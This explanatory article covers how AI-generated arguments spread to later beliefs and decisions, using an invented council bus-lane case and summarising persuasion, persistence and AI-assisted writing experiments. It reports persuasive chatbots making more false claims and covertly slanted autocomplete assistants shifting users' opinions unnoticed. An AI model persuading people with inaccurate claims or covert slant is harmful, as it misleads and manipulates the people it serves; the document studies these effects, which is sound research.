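# Tracing how AI-generated arguments shape later human beliefs and decisions

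## What does it mean to trace an AI-generated argument?

Tracing an AI-generated argument means following it from the language model that produced it, through the people who rework it and pass it on, to the beliefs and decisions it may change. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, and picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that people use through a chat window.

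In an invented example, a town council proposes a bus lane on Mill Road. A resident who dislikes the plan asks a chatbot for arguments against it and gets four, one of which is that delivery vans will divert down a side street past the primary school. The resident deletes two, adds a line about their own shop, and emails the result to the council under their own name. A neighbour hears about the vans from the resident and repeats the point to other parents. A month later a councillor votes against the bus lane, which fails by six votes to five. Did the chatbot's argument about the vans affect the outcome?

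The town is fictional, but councils do get letters like this one. The Planning Advisory Service, which supports local planning authorities, says in its *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* that English councils report growing numbers of AI-generated comments on planning applications and local plans. In *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, Thomas (2026) reported a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales.

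Many people could write such a letter. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) lists writing and information-seeking among the leading uses of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots. In the same survey, charted in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 42% of adults said they use them to search for information and 13% to get news. Letters to the council are a small part of this use. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help dealing with government.

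### What each link leaves behind

The conversation with the chatbot leaves a log of the resident's question, the model's answer, and the time of each. The resident can usually reopen it, and the company that runs the chatbot normally has a copy. The council has no copy and can't open the log, and a researcher can't simply ask for it. OpenAI publishes statistics on how people use ChatGPT, but OpenAI (2026) contains only totals and shares for large groups, with a little random noise added, and no message text. An outsider can use these statistics to learn what fraction of messages concern writing, but not whether a particular letter about Mill Road began as a chat.

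The letter's wording is the trace it leaves, and the council holds it. The letter is an AI-assisted text, meaning one that a model drafted, suggested or rewrote and that a person presents as their own. How much of the model's phrasing reaches the council depends on how heavily the resident edits, and some evidence suggests that people edit very little. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave them an AI-generated paragraph on each and asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. The participants changed the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of those changes were minor. They were recruited for the study and wrote on assigned proposals, so a shopkeeper with a grievance about a real road might well edit more. Still,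 much of the model's wording probably survives the first hand-over.

PAS notes a cruder clue in some AI-generated representations, which cite planning policies or court cases that do not exist. It also asks AI platforms to add a footer to their drafts saying that AI assisted with the response. Such a footer is a label, a notice that readers can see, and the resident can easily delete it. Watermarks (statistical patterns in a model's choice of words) and provenance records (signed metadata or a saved editing history) are meant to be more durable.

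The argument is harder to trace after the letter. The neighbour heard it in conversation, so the only record is the neighbour's memory, and people can remember an idea but forget where they got it, which psychologists call source amnesia. Even with a perfect memory, the neighbour would name the resident as the source, because the resident never mentioned a chatbot.

A change in the neighbour's opinion leaves no record unless somebody asks for that opinion before and after the change, which people don't normally do.

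The councillor's vote, by contrast, is recorded in the public minutes, perhaps with a reason given in debate. The minutes do not record what the councillor had read, and the councillor may never have seen the letter itself. Officers often summarise public comments for elected members, and software has begun to do some of that work. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which demand on a public service surged and somebody attributed the surge to AI. In a quarter of them, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, governments brought in AI tools of their own, for example to analyse consultation responses in bulk. The point about the vans might therefore reach the councillor as half a line about displaced traffic that uses none of the letter's wording.

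So the evidence is divided among several parties. The company has the chat, the council has the letter and the vote, and the neighbour has a memory. Only the resident can compare the chat with the letter.

### Origin, transmission and effect

People who ask whether AI "influenced" the vote on Mill Road may be asking whether the argument came from a model (origin), whether anyone passed it on and to whom (transmission), or whether it changed what anybody believed or did (effect). Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

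Tracing an argument's origin is complicated because its words and ideas can have different sources. Suppose the resident had worried about the vans for weeks and typed that worry into the chatbot, which turned it into two smooth paragraphs. The wording would come from the model, but the argument would come from the resident. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues varied how much the writer supplied. The AI models received either just a number for how far the writer agreed with a proposal, the writer's reasons as bullet points, or the writer's finished paragraph. A model given only the number has to supply the reasons itself, while one given a finished paragraph may add little beyond polish. A detector that examines the final text could flag all of these alike.

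Researchers can also estimate how much of a large body of text came from AI while remaining unsure about each piece. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection software's mistakes. The council could not use that figure to determine whether this resident had used a chatbot.

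Now suppose the council did know, because the resident admits using a model and produces the log, and the letter matches the model's answer almost word for word. The argument may still have influenced nobody. Perhaps an officer filed the letter unread, and the councillor had promised voters months earlier to oppose the bus lane. In that case, the argument's origin is certain, but its transmission stopped at the officer's inbox and it had no effect. Dan Peters reports in the local government magazine *The MJ* that a confirmed AI-driven campaign generated at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. That count doesn't show whether the planners considered the objections.

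The reverse can happen too. The neighbour tells the councillor, in plain words, that the vans will all come past the school. The councillor had not thought of that, and changes sides. A chatbot's argument has decided a six-to-five vote, although none of the wording involved was AI-generated. Software that correctly marked the councillor's speech as human-written would miss the chatbot's influence.

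Schmitz and colleagues show how much the questions differ in practice. They began with 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries and kept 84 cases. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort of making requests, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a statement by an official or another credible source that AI was involved. They added the last requirement because AI involvement is hard to prove. Officials made that statement in 58 cases, and only third parties did in the other 26. The cases include consultations on local plans in the United Kingdom, which are similar to the Mill Road example.

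This is testimony about origin, and much of it comes from people who read such letters for a living. It is weaker evidence on whether AI caused the surges, because demand for public services also rises when policy or the economy changes. Schmitz and colleagues plot the volumes of a dozen services from 2018 to 2025, and only some of the surges begin around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They therefore make no causal claims, but they do suggest that AI agents could make people's submissions more convincing and so more likely to shape policy. Counting submissions cannot test that hypothesis.

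### Influence as a comparison

Influence here means the difference between what a person believes or does after encountering an AI-generated argument and what they would have believed or done without it. Most of the difficulty is in determining what would have happened without the argument.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that vans will divert past the school, while an attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as opposition to the bus lane. The neighbour could accept the point about the vans and still support the bus lane because cleaner air matters more to them. Researchers commonly measure both beliefs and attitudes by asking people to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 might mean complete opposition to the bus lane and 100 complete support.

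Comparing a person's view before and after an argument mixes the argument's effect with that of everything else that happened in between. Say the neighbour stood at 60 in March, heard about the vans in April, and stood at 45 in May. The local paper also ran a string of stories about roadworks that April. Without the conversation, the neighbour might have ended up at 48, in which case the argument's influence would be 3 points, not the full 15.

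"Without it" also needs a definition. Comparing the resident's letter with no letter at all measures what the argument did, while comparing it with the letter the resident would have written unaided measures what the AI added. The two can differ a great deal. If the resident would have raised the vans anyway, in clumsier prose, the letter may have been influential even though the chatbot added almost nothing to its influence.

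Whichever alternative we pick, we cannot observe it for any individual. The neighbour either heard about the vans that April or did not, so we can see only one version of the month. The table gives invented figures for four residents, as if we could see both versions.

| Resident | Support without the argument | Support with the argument | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 52 | −18 |
| B | 55 | 55 | 0 |
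| C | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| D | 65 | 73 | +8 |
| Average | 57.5 | 52.5 | −5 |

A real investigator sees only one of the two support figures in each row, so they can never fill in the last column. They can still estimate the average influence if a coin toss decides who reads the argument, because readers and non-readers then differ only by chance in everything else, such as age, politics, car ownership and what they read in the paper. With enough people, those chance differences shrink, the readers' average settles near 52.5 and the non-readers' near 57.5, and the gap between the groups gives the average influence.

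With too few people, choosing the readers by coin flip can give a badly wrong result. If A and D happen to be the readers, they average 62.5, while B and C, who read nothing, average 47.5. The argument then seems to have raised support by 15 points, when it actually lowered support by 5.

The number of people an experiment needs depends on how much opinions vary. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. In a town where nearly everyone answers close to 50, the SD might be 5 points, so a 5-point shift would be a full SD, which is very large. Where answers range across the whole scale, the SD might be 25, and the same shift would be 0.2 SD. With an SD of 25, an experiment with 50 readers and 50 non-readers has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, too wide to detect a 5-point effect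 reliably. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 2 points.

Researchers also use the SD as a unit for comparing studies that asked their questions on different scales. Röttger and colleagues, for instance, found that readers rated writers as 7.8 points more confident on a 0–100 scale when AI had helped with the text. The ratings of the unaided paragraphs had an SD of 24.1, so the shift comes to about a third of an SD. (That is a change in how readers saw the writer. It is not a change in the readers' own opinions.)

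Percentage points measure a change in a share. If opposition to the bus lane goes from 48% of residents to 52%, it has risen by 4 percentage points. Average support on the 0–100 scale can fall by 5 points without any resident switching sides, if everyone becomes slightly less supportive. A few people near the middle can also switch sides, which is what matters in a six-to-five vote, while the average barely moves.

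An average also hides differences between people. The −5 in the table is the average for four residents. One moved 18 points against the bus lane, another moved 8 points towards it, and none moved by exactly 5. A good experiment could therefore support the claim that arguments like this one lower support by about 5 points among people like these, but it could not establish that this letter changed this councillor's vote.

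Tracing an argument is harder when people pass it on in conversation. The neighbour never read the letter but heard its argument from the resident, so a study comparing readers with non-readers would wrongly count the neighbour as unexposed. Spillover is the effect on people who were not exposed themselves but heard the argument from someone who was. If it moves non-readers in the same direction as readers, the difference between the groups shrinks and the study underestimates the argument's influence, especially where the argument has spread widely.

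## How far do AI-written arguments move people, and how much of the change lasts?

Researchers have now compared randomly assigned groups totaling tens of thousands of people, mostly in survey experiments, where recruited participants read or discuss something and then give their opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to persuade the participant of a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end.

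That gap averaged 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. The effect varied between models and between versions of the same model. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. Giving a model details about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would produce an effect of about 16 points overall and 26 among people who initially disagreed.

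Participants spent nine minutes on the average conversation. Few people in Mill Road, and certainly not the council, will spend that long discussing a bus lane with a chatbot instructed to oppose it. The resident's letter is closer to another condition in the same experiments, where people read a 200-word AI-generated message and could not reply. In the accepted version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9. Conversation added 2.94 and 3.60 points respectively. The message alone therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, which matters for arguments that people pass on as text. But these readers had agreed to read the message, and a council officer can file a letter without opening it.

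### Voters and candidates

Opinions about a presidential candidate are probably harder to shift than opinions about a policy that most people rarely consider. Two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump (404 Media, *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*).

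Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections. Supporters of the opposing side shifted by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note double-digit effects in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people probably had a settled view.

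Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was about 3 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris chatbot than after the pro-Trump one. That gap combines the effects of both chatbots, which pushed in opposite directions. The corresponding gaps in Canada and Poland were about 6 to 10 points. Some of the American change came from existing supporters becoming more inclined to vote, rather than from people switching candidates. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one, 2.4 points.

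### Compared with human persuaders

To find out what the AI added, researchers have to compare its arguments with arguments from people.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 results from seven studies that compared how persuasive AI and people are, with 17,422 participants in total. AI's average advantage was 0.02 SD, or half a point if opinions have an SD of 25 points, and this difference could easily be due to chance. But the results varied a lot. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest reflects chance, so an average near zero does not mean that AI and people are equally persuasive everywhere.

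The AI model, the topic, and whether people read a single message or had a conversation together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, but none of these factors reliably explained it alone. The 82% figure deserves little weight, because a formula with several adjustable parts can fit 12 results well by luck. The search for studies also ended in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7.

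Newer models have been more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people in two experiments. They object to comparisons between AI and political ads that take the ad figure from earlier experiments with other participants. 404 Media had made such a comparison when it described the 3.9-point shift towards Harris as four times the effect of television-style political ads. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people either chatted with an AI or watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. Both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower in-state tuition fees. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

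On a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so Chen and colleagues used an ad figure from another group of participants. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. These figures are based on how many people changed category, so they are not comparable with the average shifts on a 0–100 scale that Hackenburg and colleagues report. The comparison between ads and chatbots was also uneven, because the typical chatbot wrote about 600 words and an ad lasts a minute at most.

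The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error overlap, though the order was the same on both issues.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten UK policy positions, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching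 them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Effects in the table are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 debaters who came back and practised for about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The tool let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated individual scores for 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none reliably beat the AI average.

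In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference arose partly because more people donated after talking to the AI (by 6 percentage points) and partly because their donations were larger.

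A donation is better evidence than a rating because it costs the participant money. But the decision involved less than a pound, which the participant had only just earned, and it came minutes after the appeal.

The first row of the table is probably the most relevant to Mill Road, because a resident who would otherwise have written alone is an ordinary person, without eight hours of research or a prize to win. But the 8.2-point lead comes from live conversation with a model that, unlike a letter, can answer objections as they arise.

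### Quantity of information

The evidence suggests that the AI has a lead because it supplies more information. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, while the same models without these limits did 4.2 points better.

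Holding the AI to human speed and length also cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. These are statements that somebody could look up, such as how many delivery vans use Mill Road each day. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims per conversation alone accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. After taking that number into account, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders.

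The 2025 experiments had also supported this. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions in the three experiments, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

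As another test, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots in Canada to avoid facts and evidence. The chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points over the chat when it could use facts, and by 2.5 points when it was told not to. The same instruction made no clear difference to voting intentions for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

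Chen and colleagues have the best evidence against the explanation. They reused the 2025 instruction to concentrate on facts and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. The rating for sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people moved, but the rating for suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had a strong relationship with it. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already seems to be starting to agree.

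These results conflict less than they first appear to, because telling a model to use facts does not necessarily make it use more of them, and a rating of how prominent evidence is in a conversation does not measure the number of claims. GPT-5 may already have been including a lot of information in its replies. Even so, the GPT-5 result is inconsistent with a simple rule that more facts persuade more people.

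Quantity of information is the best-supported mechanism so far, but none of these experiments isolated it. Slowing the AI down changed the length of its messages, the waiting time and the number of claims all at once. A person who receives 37 claims may add them up, happen on the one that matters to them, or assume that a case with so much behind it must be strong. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of these happens. The difference matters for tracing because the neighbour might repeat a single persuasive claim to other parents, as with the vans, but if the number of claims was what persuaded them, there may be no particular argument to follow.

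When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, the models made 22 claims per conversation and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

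The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. False claims did not visibly reduce persuasion either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A planning objection that cites an invented court case might therefore persuade a reader who doesn't check the citation.

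### Persistence

Persistence is the share of an immediate change in opinion that is still present at a later follow-up:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{effect at follow-up}}{\text{effect immediately afterwards}}$$

Both effects have to be measured as differences between people who saw the argument and people who did not. Suppose a coin toss decides which Mill Road residents read the letter, and their average support for the bus lane is as follows.

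| | Before | Right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 57.5 | 52.5 | 54 |
| Non-readers | 57.5 | 57.5 | 56 |
| Effect | 0 | −5 | −2 |

The letter's persistence is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. Non-readers also fell by 1.5 points over the same period. An investigator who followed only the readers would find them 3.5 points below where they started, wrongly credit the whole drop to the letter, and report a persistence of 70%.

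One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues retained 36% of the effect in one set of conversations and 42% in another. If the effect of a written message faded at the same rate, GPT-4o's 6.1 points would shrink to about 2.4 after a month, which is roughly the time between the letter and the vote in the Mill Road story.

Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants more than a month later and estimated that about a third of the effect remained. They used a different method, measuring how much each person changed right after the chat and calculating how well that predicted the same person's change at follow-up. The result was 0.34, where 1 would mean that the change lasted in full and 0 that it had disappeared.

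People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and this method can count that variation as lasting persuasion. Someone whose usual view is 60 might happen to answer 55 before the chat, then 60 just after it and 60 again a month later. The calculation would show a 5-point change that lasted in full, although the chatbot changed nothing. Adjusting for the first answer, as Lin and colleagues do, does not remove the problem, because the second and third answers still agree for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. They ran simulations to support the method, but the simulations assume that the chatbot caused every change between the first two answers.

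Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues also made that comparison and found that 26% of the effect persisted. By then, the effect on candidate preference was so small, and the sample so reduced, that they could not distinguish it from zero. The 3.9-point shift towards Harris is good evidence that a chatbot can change voters' preferences on the day, but much weaker evidence about their preferences a month later.

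Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, recontacting people from their policy experiments in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a persistence of 14%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which puts its persistence between about 3% and 26%. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

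Results were less clear for GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, describes a study in which participants discussed legal kidney markets and free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot and answered follow-up questions after 1, 7 and 18 weeks. The chatbot used four kinds of argument, and all of them shifted attitudes at first. At seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, though some overall change remained at 18 weeks. This could mean that the effects of stories last longer than those of facts, even though facts seem to persuade more at first. But with four kinds of argument tested at several dates, one can easily come out ahead by chance.

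The follow-ups suggest that a quarter to two-fifths of the effect remains after a month, and perhaps a seventh after most of a year. These results don't form a single decay curve because the studies used different models, issues and participants. The studies also followed people after just one or a few sessions. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may encounter the same argument again before the first effect has faded, which Hackenburg and colleagues identify as a question for future work.

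### Dropout and guessing

Some participants never answer the follow-up. In the Mill Road example, suppose the 2-point effect comes only from the 70% of readers who returned. If the missing 30% had gone back to their old opinions, the average effect across all readers would be 1.4 points and persistence would be 28%. If they had kept the full 5 points, the figures would be 2.9 points and 58%. The follow-up data alone can't show which is right.

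Lin and colleagues lost 16% of their participants. When they assumed that all of these people had returned to their original views, their estimate fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The 2026 follow-up lost more, with only 2,782 of roughly 4,000 people coming back. The same harsh assumption would cut the persistence of the AI's effect from 14% to about 10%. Hackenburg and colleagues sensibly recalculated the immediate effect using only the conversations they could follow up, so that they compared the immediate and later effects in the same people.

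Dropout distorts the results more when it differs between groups. If the readers who were annoyed by the letter are the ones who skip the second survey, the remaining readers will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Uneven dropout can happen even within a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 2% and 4% of participants after the conversation had begun, with some signs that the losses differed between conditions. Their main results barely changed when they replaced each missing final rating with the person's original rating, which assumes the chatbot had no effect on that person.

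The other difficulty is that participants may guess what result the researchers want and provide it. In the voter experiments, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). After several minutes with a polite chatbot, a participant might move their rating toward its position out of courtesy.

Such courtesy could make persistence look either lower or higher than it was. Suppose 2 of the 5 points in the Mill Road example were politeness that wore off within the month. The letter's real effect would then be 3 points at first and 2 at follow-up, so persistence would be 67% instead of 40%. But if participants remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, the change looks more durable than it was.

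Politeness probably does not explain most of these experiments' results. Participants would have had to be more polite to a fast AI than to a slow one, and more polite to an AI than to a world champion debater, without being told which they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues add that politeness is unlikely to explain a difference that remains five to ten months later. That argument applies to the 1.9 points they could still detect, but much less to the 11 points that had disappeared by then, some of which may never have been a change of mind.

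## Does writing with an AI change what the writer believes?

In the experiments described so far, people read an AI's arguments or debated them. The Mill Road resident also puts an AI's argument in a letter and signs it, which might change the resident's own view before the council reads it. Research on this question largely starts from an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*.

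Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue when they paused for about a second and a half. They could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key. Without telling participants, the researchers had split the assisted writers into two groups and instructed the model to argue in one group that social media is good for society and in the other that it is bad.

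After writing, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. Because the shifts went in opposite directions, the content of the suggestions must have mattered, not just the presence of an assistant.

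### Changed text and changed minds

The essays shifted towards the assistant's side more than the writers' opinions did. Judges who rated the essays sentence by sentence found a shift of about 0.5 SD, more than twice the shift in the survey. Some people probably accepted the assistant's sentences to finish sooner, since the slant was strongest in the essays that people wrote fastest. An investigator who inferred the writers' beliefs from their essays would therefore have overestimated how much those beliefs changed.

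Other experiments measured only the text people wrote. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate, who had a male name in some versions of the profile and a female name in others. Among students whose AI assistant was instructed to stereotype, the share of sentences about achievement or independence was 24 percentage points higher in plans for men than for women. The gap was 12 points among students who wrote alone and 3 points among those with a neutral assistant. Students who kept a stereotyped sentence may have believed it, or may just have wanted to finish the task.

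Ordinary chatbots can change a text's position too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among people who had the chatbot generate much of their essay than among people without one. But these heavy users chose to rely on it, and people without a firm opinion may be more inclined to do so.

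Participants in a study by Röttger and colleagues preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. The AI may have found better words for what they already thought, or their opinion may have shifted towards what the AI wrote.

### Autocomplete and attitudes

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues measured the opinions of 2,582 participants across two experiments. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

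*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour standardised tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

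Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. That is roughly 12 points on a 0–100 scale, similar to the effects of persuasive chatbots, although a five-point question measures opinion more coarsely. The fixed list had a smaller effect than the assistant.

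About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted as well. They were self-selected, so comparing them with the control group is risky. In the 2023 experiment, people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that happened here too, this group started further from the AI's position than average, and the comparison would understate how far they moved.

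The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers asked for people's opinions weeks beforehand, then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant continued the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Unlike people who wrote alone, those who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position.

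Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were imbalanced. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 30% of people noticed the imbalance when the suggestions opposed their view, but only 10% did when the suggestions supported it.

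In both studies, the researchers told the assistant which side to take. The studies show that a slanted assistant can shift its user's opinion, but not how often everyday assistants do.

### From suggestion to sentence

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a session with a slanted assistant, replaying the session and pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. These logs help explain that experiment's result but don't independently confirm it.

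A suggestion appears when the writer pauses, often to work out what to say next, and the writer stops thinking to read it. One participant said of that moment, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing". Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a typical 250-second session. People took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those who wrote alone, apparently because reading and judging suggestions took up most of the time they saved on typing.

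After reading a suggestion, the writer decides whether they agree with it, which is easier than working out what they think. Many interviewees accepted a sentence if it didn't contradict what they planned to say. Some took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. Two said that after several good suggestions, they began pressing tab to accept them without reading to the end.

Writers then made the accepted text their own by shortening it, changing a word or adding a personal example, but usually kept its main idea. One person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Rejected suggestions could also affect the essay, because people who disagreed with a point sometimes wrote a rebuttal. The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything.

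Suppose the Mill Road resident had used such an assistant and paused after typing "The bus lane will". They might read a suggestion about delivery vans, agree with it, add a line about their own shop, and never mention the parking problem they had been about to raise.

Bhat and colleagues sorted the text in the logs into 20 topics and found that people with either assistant wrote about a narrower range of ideas than people without one. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users submitted.

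Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of that topic appearing in the essay by 3.97, and the odds of the writer discussing it in their own words by 1.65. For a topic that 20% of people would otherwise mention, these multipliers would raise the share to about 50% and 29%. They probably overstate the assistant's effect, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction gets more suggestions about it. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. Users of the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, while users of the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

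### Exposure, self-persuasion or a narrower choice

The assistant might persuade people simply by showing them arguments they hadn't considered. If so, reading the same arguments should persuade them as much as writing with the assistant does.

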